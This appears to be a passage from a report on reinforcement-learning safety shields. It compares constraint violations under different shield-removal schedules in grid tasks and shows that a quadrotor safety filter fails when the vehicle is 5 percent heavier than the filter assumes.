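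| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

Removing the shield gradually left almost no violations, probably because the agent received occasional penalties while the shield still prevented most mistakes. Even after a sudden removal, agents ended with half as many violations as those that had never had a shield. This seems to contradict the Snake result, where early shielding made the results worse.

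Two differences probably account for it. The Snake policies could no longer learn when they lost their shield, whereas Carr and colleagues' agents had up to 4,000 more episodes to adapt. The grid tasks were also very hard to learn without help. In one, an agent acting at random without a shield reached its goal about 1 percent of the time, so the unshielded learners were a weaker baseline than the competent unshielded Snake player. Carr and colleagues did not test agents that had the shield throughout training and then lost it with no chance to adapt, which is the case that matters most for a finished system.

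A shield can also fail while it is running if one of its assumptions no longer holds. Kushwaha and Biron made their simulated quadrotor 5 percent heavier than the filter assumed. The SAC policies shielded in training had broken no covered limit at the normal weight, but with the extra weight they broke at least one in every 3D episode. Giving the filter an accurate physical model of the normal quadrotor made no difference. The motors could vary their thrust by only 10 percent around the level needed to hover, and the extra weight used up half of that.

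The violation rate at the normal weight did not predict this. Two groups of policies without a filter had also broken no covered limit in 3D at that weight. With the extra weight, the group trained with an automatically adjusted penalty was unsafe in every episode, and the group trained with a fixed penalty was unsafe in 65 percent of hovering episodes and 73 percent of path-following episodes.
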